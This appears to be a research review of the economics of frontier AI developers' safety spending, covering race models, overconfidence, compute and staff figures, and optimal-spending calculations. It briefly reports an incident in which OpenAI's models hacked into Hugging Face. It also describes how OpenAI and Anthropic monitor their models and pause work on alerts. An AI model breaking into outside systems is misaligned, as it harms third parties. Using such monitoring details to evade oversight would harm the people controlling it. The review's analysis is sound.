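# Overconfidence, reputation and competition in AI developers' ambition and safety spending

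## Who sets the budgets at AI companies, and the ideas needed to judge them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The research group Epoch AI tracks five of the leading ones: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). A developer's ambition is how capable a system it decides to build and how soon. Its safety spending is the money, computing power, staff and time it decides to devote to making its systems less likely to cause harm. The two decisions draw on the same resources, and people who study these companies disagree about what drives those decisions.

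### What a frontier developer chooses

Compute is the resource in shortest supply. It consists of the chips, data centres and electricity that a company needs to train, study and run its models. Companies use most of their compute to serve customers and do research. Serving customers means running finished models that answer questions or write code for them. The research is either capability research, which aims to build stronger models, or safety research, which looks for ways models fail or misbehave and for ways to control them.

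Dean and Larsen (2026) use finer categories in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes that companies publish how they use compute. They count separately the classifiers (small models that screen customers' requests for misuse) and the idle chips, such as spares and new racks that nobody has switched on. They also note that categories overlap when a company trains its next model on conversations with customers, because the compute that served those customers has then contributed to capability as well.

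Capability research is mostly trial and error. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs behind released models. The shares were roughly 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the pattern matters for safety budgets because managers can move compute from one experiment to another, or from capability to safety, without abandoning a model halfway through its training.

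Whatever resources the people who set budgets move, someone inside the company wanted them for something else. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the company would not have enough compute even for its top two products, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

Companies also choose when to release a model. Releasing early lets a company collect revenue and learn from how people use the model, but leaves less time to test it and fix problems beforehand. If the company waits, a rival may reach the customers first.

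### Who decides, and what they stand to gain or lose

Senior executives make most of the day-to-day choices. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, discussed the company's daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers in *Krishna Rao* (2026), an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. Safety research is not listed separately and presumably comes out of the first two, though a podcast summary may not give the full breakdown.

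At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), in The Irish Times, so a handful of people decide which ideas get tested. Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on reasoning models, asked for more compute and staff to pursue a different line of research. People close to him said the leadership refused, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the existing approach was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the wider charge that the company was giving long-term research too few resources, and said such research still took most of its compute.

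Founders are at the top of this order. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Brockman, a co-founder, was running its daily operations by August 2026, according to *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026). Success gives founders status, usually wealth, and influence over a technology they expect to change the world. They can lose all of this if they fall behind. Research leads have a narrower stake: compute for their own projects and credit if those projects work.

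Investors pay for the compute and want a return on it. *High-wire act* (2026), in DT Next, reported that as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, it dropped projects it saw as "side quests", including its video generator, and turned to coding tools that businesses would buy. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does, but their possible gain has no such limit. Directors, by contrast, risk lawsuits and their reputations if they approve something reckless. They can replace the chief executive and refuse large commitments, but how much of that power they can use depends on who appoints them and who owns the company.

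### What counts as safety spending

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts much of the technical work into assessing risks, training more trustworthy models, and monitoring models and intervening when something goes wrong. For a company's budget it helps to divide safety spending into five parts:

- safety research, which develops ways to understand and control models;
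- testing before release, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- monitoring of models in use, by customers and inside the company;
- security, which keeps thieves away from the models and keeps models under test away from other people's computers;
- accepted delay, meaning the revenue and the lead over rivals that a company gives up when it waits.

Delay is the easiest part of safety spending to overlook because it has no line in the accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). The pause may have cost OpenAI more than a good deal of safety research would, but it would not show up in a count of safety staff.

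It is also hard to say what counts as safety research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to follow instructions. After its initial training, a model has learned only to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that researchers first developed this method as a safety technique. A model that does what people ask is less likely to do something nobody wanted, but it is also a far better product. A company could therefore honestly record the cost under safety, under capability, or half under each.

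The rule for classifying work as capability or safety changes how much a company appears to spend on each. When Anthropic published its division of compute in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it counted work that served both aims equally as capability work. Its figure for safety (about 6% of research compute in a sample week, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*) is therefore on the low side. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also recommend leaning toward the capability label. They want a definition that could support limits on capability research, and such limits would tempt companies to relabel capability work as safety. They argue that it is better to count some harmless work as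 capability work than to leave out real capability work. A looser rule would let a company present ordinary product development as safety work. Comparing two companies' percentages is therefore of little use without knowing how each classified its work.

### Costs that fall on others, and the prize for being first

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it. A driver who speeds gets home sooner, while pedestrians bear part of the risk. He still takes some care because he could be hurt too, but less than he would if he gave the pedestrians' safety as much weight as his own.

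The same arithmetic applies to a company. Suppose a $10 million test would lower the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would save society $50 million on average, five times its cost. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, the test would save the company only $5 million, which is less than the test costs. A manager who looks only at profit will skip it, even if they understand the risk and mean no harm.

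Some of the benefits of a company's safety spending can also go to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may spend too little on safety because others get part of the value of a safer model without paying for it. Competition among the firms, however, generally raises their own safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The paper is about harms such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation, and this result may not apply to catastrophic accidents, but it counts against any blanket claim that competition lowers safety spending.

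A first-mover prize is the extra profit or influence that goes to whoever gets somewhere first. Commuters get used to buying from the first café to open beside a new railway station, and a second café with equally good coffee may never win them over. The larger the prize, the more a competitor loses by a week's delay.

It remains unclear how large the prize in AI is and what wins it. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that OpenAI's advantage now lies more in the habits of ChatGPT's users than in having the best model. OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that if the leading companies' models keep improving fast and roughly in step, the company with the most compute will eventually win. On that view, a short delay harms a company's prospects less than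 it would if users' habits decided the winner, but while a chip is used for safety research, the company can't use it to compete.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is more confidence than a person deserves to have. The reference entry *Overconfidence* distinguishes it from optimism because it is judged against a standard of accuracy. A founder with good grounds for expecting to succeed is not overconfident. The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy divide overconfidence into three types in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), which is also the source of the quiz examples here.

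Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly. For example, a student might believe she got five questions out of ten right when she got three. A company makes the same mistake if it expects its safeguards to stop nearly all misuse and they stop half.

Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. If each of five companies believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong.

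Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. Researchers study it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges are too narrow, and contain the true figure less than half the time. An executive who puts the chance of a serious accident between 1% and 2%, when the evidence would allow anything up to 20%, is overprecise even if the true figure is low.

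Moore and Healy show why these should be treated as separate traits. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely partly on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose a student expects everyone to score about 5 on a quiz, but it proves hard and she gets 2. Her sense of how she did is accurate, but she does not fully trust it. If she gives her earlier expectation one-third of the weight, she guesses 3 for herself. If she gives it two-thirds of the weight for her classmates, she guesses 4 for them, so she overestimates her own score while believing she did worse than they did.

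Keeping control of a model more capable than any before it is surely hard. On this theory, a developer may well overrate its own safeguards without believing they are better than a rival's, so evidence that it holds one belief is not evidence that it holds the other. The comparison with the students is loose, because they were judging a quiz they had just taken, while a developer is judging something it has yet to do.

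The subject of a company's overconfidence matters as much as its form. Overconfidence about capability means overrating how strong a system the company can build, how soon it can build it, or how likely it is to win. This raises ambition but need not lower caution, because someone who wrongly expects an immensely powerful system next year has, given that belief, more reason to prepare for it. Overconfidence about safety means overrating the company's ability to prevent harm, which directly weakens the case for spending on safety. It may also last longer, because customers and benchmark tests expose a weak model within days, while a weak safeguard can look sound until somebody attacks it.

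### Reputation and accountability

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that a company with a better reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract customers and the best staff. A company also has a reputation for capability, which is what those same people believe about its technical lead. An action that improves one reputation can harm the other. For example, a long delay may persuade some customers that the company is careful but make others think it is slow.

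Outsiders' beliefs about a product's safety can also be wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares AI models with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge. People could wait to see which products fail, but that is a poor method when the first failure might be irreversible. Developers therefore earn a good reputation for the care that outsiders can see, or think they see.

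Accountability works through costs that someone outside the company can impose, such as court damages, a regulator's fine, a higher insurance premium, or a sale delayed by an auditor's bad report. These costs are separate from damage to reputation. An inspector who finds an accident that a company hid can fine it even if the public never takes an interest, and a company can lose customers over a false rumour without owing anyone money.

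In practice the two often mix, since a lawsuit also brings bad publicity, and one can turn into the other. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures where false reporting carries a penalty, eventually in financial filings or under a legal requirement. A company that published the same percentage in a blog post would risk only its reputation.

### Five explanations

These ideas support five explanations of why companies spend what they do on safety, and each explanation suggests a different way to increase that spending.

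| Explanation | What holds safety spending down | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A company that slows down alone may lose the first-mover prize to a rival | Rules or agreements that slow all the rivals together, or a smaller prize |
| Overconfidence | Leaders overrate their safeguards, their chances or the precision of their forecasts | Evidence that corrects those beliefs before an accident does |
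| Reputation | Customers, staff and investors cannot see care, or admire a technical lead more | Ways for outsiders to check safety, and buyers who choose by it |
| Ownership | The people in control gain more from speed than from caution | Owners and directors with other aims and the power to refuse |
| Accountability | Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company | Courts, regulators, insurers or auditors who make the company pay |

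More than one of these accounts can be true at once, and a single event can fit several. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in might mean that its leaders had learned their controls were weaker than they thought, but it might equally mean that they feared for the company's reputation or expected to end up in court. The accounts differ more clearly in what they imply about a founder whose beliefs are already accurate. That founder would slow down without outside pressure if overconfidence is the main cause, but would hurry despite seeing the danger if competition is.

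## How much AI companies spend on safety

These explanations would be easier to test if outsiders knew how much the companies spend on safety. No frontier developer publishes a full account, so only partial figures are available for compute, staff and publications. The best of these figures suggest that safety gets well under a tenth of research compute and of staff, but each has weaknesses, and correcting them could change it substantially.

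### Compute

The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety from 13 to 20 July 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a company should divide its chips, reports that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for that week's work. Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The 6% is self-reported, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor such numbers.

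Anthropic published a second number, 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it means. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* both reported it as the share of compute for AI-conducted research that went to safety. If they are right, that share was twice the 6% for Anthropic's research overall. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind. Ghaffary, for Bloomberg, wrote that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is a different activity from safety research. The Reuters reading has more support, but the 6% figure is safer to cite.

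In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute used to monitor models during training and testing at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies considerably between workloads. Inference compute is the compute used to run a model rather than adjust it. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. Serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

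Monitoring adds a fifth to the compute used for the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total compute. The requirement originally covered tests and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, when the model was advanced and could use tools such as a code interpreter. OpenAI later added all tool-using work by its strongest model, Astra. If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the total. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute, so the company bears the cost.

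Anthropic has described how much monitoring it does but not what it costs. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Its monitors screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers.

One-off costs are even harder to estimate. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The higher figure is 0.3% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The price of the paused chips would overstate the loss because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief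 scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, compute "moved rather than stopped" when OpenAI restricted its research systems in July.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the pledge and that executives turned down the team's requests for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Even if kept, the pledge would have had limited value because it excluded compute acquired later. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of what it had at the start is 2.5% of what it has three years later.

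### Staff and publications

The best-known headcount appeared in a Bloomberg Opinion column in March 2026. The columnist had asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. When they declined to say, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

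Glass.ai used a broad definition. It counted work on security and on protecting users' mental health as well as research into controlling models. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. But a search of public profiles misses anybody who does not describe their job online, and some of the people it did find may do little safety work.

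OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the count was too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said the estimate that it had 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety work was part of all its key teams. This is plausible, since an engineer who builds a model may spend a day a week testing it for dangerous behaviour without being counted as safety staff, but outsiders cannot check it while the companies withhold their figures. If Glass.ai had missed half the safety staff, the true share would still be below 7%.

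Publications give a different view. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post of January 2026 whose author thinks the share should be very high, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), the author gave each title to a Google language model, which estimated how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The author then fitted a trend to each company's share:

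| Company | Publications | Safety's share over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts, 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, from 2023 | Rising slightly |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts, 2021–2025 | Falling steadily |

Anthropic's decline is surprising given its reputation, but its safety research may not have shrunk. The author suggests that the teams behind products such as its coding tool may have begun to publish more, which would lower safety's share of its publications without any reduction in safety research. OpenAI's trend rests on about six posts a year, so one or two extra safety posts could change it noticeably. Titles are also a poor measure of effort, because a short policy note and a year-long experiment each count once.

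For AI research as a whole, universities included, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that 1–3% of publications are about safety.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

The plainest obstacle is that each percentage is a share of a different total. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. To turn it into a share of all compute, one has to know how much of the total goes to research. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 60% for Anthropic in 2025. So of every 100 chips, 60 do research, and safety gets 6% of those 60:

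0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036, or 3.6% of all compute.

The answer depends on the 60%, which is uncertain. Epoch AI relied on The Information's reporting of Anthropic's finances, including projections that the company considered optimistic. Anthropic's filing to go public, which Gan also uses, shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That includes research, free users and the company's own use of its models. Safety's share of all compute would be 4.4% if research took 73%, and 3% if research took 50%.

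According to the same filing, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and 3.6% of that is about $200 million. This rough estimate assumes that the sample week in July was typical of the months before it and that an hour on a chip costs the same whatever the chip is doing. It leaves out salaries and any compute used to screen customers' requests for misuse.

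Unclear categories also make safety spending hard to measure. Glass.ai counts a security engineer who protects a model from theft as safety staff, but that engineer may use almost no research compute. Under Anthropic's rule, an experiment that serves safety and capability equally counts as capability work, but it might still appear in a blog post with "safety" in the title. OpenAI's monitoring system is a running cost that rises with the amount of work it monitors, so a company could double its monitoring bill by training twice as many models, without making anyone safer.

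The figures also depend on when they were measured. Anthropic chose which week to measure, and a single week cannot show what is normal or whether safety's share is growing. A large training run that week would have lowered the share, and heavy testing before a release might have raised it. OpenAI's 20% dates from the weeks after a break-in, when its attention to monitoring was unusually high. Companies that publish voluntarily can also stop if the next number looks worse.

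The similarity between the 3.4% of staff and the 3.6% of compute does not confirm either figure, because the first covers four companies and many kinds of safety job, while the second covers research at one company. Nor does OpenAI's 20% show that it spends more on safety than Anthropic. Repeated figures from one company, classified the same way each time, would be far more informative than a ranking, because they would at least show whether safety's share was rising or falling.

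### How much would be enough

Judging whether 4% or 6% is too little for a company to spend on safety requires a benchmark. Some researchers have proposed one directly. In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Economists have tried to calculate a benchmark from the value of the lives at risk or from what additional safety research might achieve.

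In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million, when they decide whether, say, a safer road is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a person each year, and a country could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually.

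Jones cautions that safety spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed half of it would be worth half as much. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if the people deciding care nothing for future generations.

The value placed on life matters nearly as much. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of GDP once, or 0.7% a year for twenty years. This is much less than the 5% that follows from valuing a life at $10 million, but it is still a very large sum.

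*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at a higher figure. It finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to make a good outcome from transformative AI certain. This holds even for the risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are among the lowest that any expert has given. But the figure assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, and no available remedy does that.

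None of these sums translates directly into a company's budget. One per cent of US GDP is around $300 billion a year, more than ten times what Anthropic was spending on all its compute in mid-2026, and safety researchers probably could not quickly put that much money to good use. The calculations still make a strong case that reducing the risk is worth far more to society than the companies now spend on it, provided the risk is anywhere near 1% and research can reduce it.

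Gan's model is narrower and covers only how to divide compute. It follows one company over an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. By the conversion above, Anthropic's safety share was slightly below 5%.

In the model, the danger in any month is

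(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly risk of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the risk in each further step of capability, and v is the speed at which capability advances. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each month of safety work at the 5% share raises S enough to lower all later danger by about 8%. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

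More compute speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance through studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

Gan then moves compute from customers to safety, leaving capability research unchanged. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff, safety can have a constant 14.8% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share as capability grows, the probability falls to 51% for the same loss to customers. This is because safety knowledge gained early gives protection for longer, and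 customers lose less when compute is taken from them early, while models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. The plan cuts the total danger, H, by about half whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, and the final probabilities differ because the starting ones do. The model therefore cannot help anyone decide which starting risk is correct.

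The risk keeps falling as customers give up more, but each further sacrifice buys less, especially if the company leaves capability research alone:

| Services customers give up | Only customers' compute goes to safety | Research may also shrink; customers can use all the chips it frees after the takeoff | Research may also shrink; customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
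| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The percentages are probabilities of catastrophe, starting from 75%. Slowing research helps because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also delays better models for customers. Gan finds that once research uses more than 64% of total compute, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that it may have passed that point, though the 73% in its filing also covers free users and internal use.

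The model's weakest assumption is how productive safety research is. Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that a more cautious regime would lower the risk to 40%. He treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how effective safety research would have to be to produce that drop. The 8% a month therefore comes from forecasters' opinion, and nobody has measured it. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because an AI still under human control can help make its successors safe. In one variant where the danger continues afterwards, the plan with a constant safety share leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

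Gan's calculation leaves out rivals almost entirely, except for a 12-month limit on delay that represents a competitor who might catch up. A company that slows its research loses time and some of its customers' services, but no competitor overtakes it. Gan covers competing companies in a separate paper.

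## The case that competition makes companies underspend on safety

A company could know the risks of its work exactly, sincerely want to avoid them, and still spend too little on safety because it has competitors. If it moves faster, it keeps all the benefits of earlier revenue and a better chance of leading the market, while other people would bear most of the loss if its haste contributed to a catastrophe. If it slows down, it falls behind its competitors in exchange for a small gain in safety that everyone shares.

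Its rivals face the same choice, so they hurry too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and none gains much because their relative positions hardly change.

Good intentions may not stop AI companies from racing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the people who run these companies are basically rational and believe that whoever wins the race will in effect decide the fate of humanity. A leader who believes this, and who trusts their own motives more than a rival's, has both moral and commercial reasons to hurry.

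### The original race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument into a formal model in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level alone determines the chance of disaster.

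Suppose safety runs from 0, where disaster is certain, to 1, where there is no risk of it, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. A team with a capability of 3 that takes every precaution scores 2. A rival with a capability of 2.5 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 2.3, so it wins and brings an 80% chance of disaster. If the first team expects this, it will take fewer precautions, which gives the rival a reason to cut its own further.

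*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes this as a race to the bottom on safety. The pressure is weaker when teams differ greatly in capability, because a team well ahead gives up little of its lead by being careful. It is stronger when teams feel more "enmity", meaning each minds more if another wins.

The teams choose their safety levels only once and cannot react to each other during the race. Later models relax these assumptions in different ways, and their predictions about when companies race differ.

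### Why three companies would hurry towards a danger they can see

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his single-company takeoff model to three rivals. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to give to capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. With a capability share of 50%, the takeoff again lasts 18 months. Halving that share adds only about four months, because research has diminishing returns and compute doubles every six months, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

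The danger builds up as before, but each company now produces only a third of it, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three.

A company that finishes earlier gets its profits sooner, which Gan values at 0.25% a month, and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth three times what each company has without it. A company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins this prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

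Suppose that taking one month longer would let all three companies cut the total danger by 5 points, where a point is 0.01 of cumulative hazard. Each company would lose 0.25% of its expected value because its profits would come later, but its chance of winning the prize would not change. Together, the three companies would clearly benefit from the extra month.

A company that waits alone removes only a third of those 5 points, or about 1.7. It loses 0.25% because its profits arrive later and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It would therefore lose 2.75% to gain about 1.7%, so a rational company won't wait alone, even though all three companies would be better off if they all waited.

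For a company to wait alone, a month's delay by everyone would have to remove at least three times 2.75 points. Gan calls this the racing hurdle and divides it into three parts:

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π = 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at half. The first term is ordinary impatience for profits. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The third is the contest for the prize. Under a common rule for all three companies, the benefit of delay would have to exceed only the first term, so far more delay would be justified.

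| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company chooses, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month path almost stops capability research, so the last row is probably a better guide to what a rule could achieve in practice.

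Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each company count all the danger its own research adds, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share of the gap is 65% if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

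Gan offers all these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. He kept the forecasters' 18 months and 75%, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to put half their compute into research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies knew about the danger and hurried anyway, but it cannot establish that competition is why real companies hurry.

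If a company believes the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make it spend half or more of its compute on research, even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. A company whose leaders believed those figures could behave just like one that saw a 75% risk and feared its rivals.

The model also explains only one part of safety spending, the delay that companies accept. Gan holds the budget for safety research fixed, and he points out that the companies in his model would raise it if they could, because they don't consider income from customers. A different model is needed to explain why competition would shrink the budget itself.

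### How the number of companies matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

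The model also has a critical number of companies, above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer companies, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita added that a company in this position might sincerely support rules for the whole industry, because they would relieve the pressure to keep up.

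More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger changes at the same critical number of competitors. When there are few competitors, a company with more resources can put more into both safety and speed. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few companies, although it might reduce it in one with many.

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the least restricted version determines the chance of catastrophe. Two competitors are more dangerous than one, but adding a third or fourth makes developers less reckless, because a slightly more powerful product raises a company's odds of success by less when it has many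 rivals.

Polborn's and Gan's models disagree because they differ on how much of the danger a single company controls. In Polborn's, a developer that goes further than the others raises the danger for everybody by the full amount, however many rivals it has. In Gan's, each newcomer reduces the share of the danger that any one company controls, so each has less reason to be careful. With two companies in his model, 11% of compute goes into research. With three, the figure is 50%, and with four it is 95%. When Gan keeps the danger from each company constant as others join, competitive pressure peaks at three companies, although the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

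The models therefore support the claim that rivalry is more dangerous than a single developer. They give much less support to the claim that five companies are worse than three. They also leave out problems that a single developer would bring, such as its power over everybody else.

Polborn also finds that the most reckless developer determines how far the others loosen their restrictions. Once one company has loosened its restrictions, a careful rival gains no safety by keeping its own and is more likely to lose, so it loosens them too. If the more powerful product is likely enough to win, every developer loosens its restrictions as far as possible, even if they all care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

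### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of a terrible disaster need not frighten everybody into waiting. Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to two companies that are each ready to deploy AGI.

The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and is worth V, of which the other side gets a share, S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are:

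Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has an even chance of being safe, a safe system is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. A leader that deploys expects 50 − 500 − 10, a loss of 460, while the follower expects a loss of 500. The leader's expected loss is large, but it is 40 smaller than if it let its rival deploy instead. If each side would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 4,960 and the follower 5,000, so the difference is still 40.

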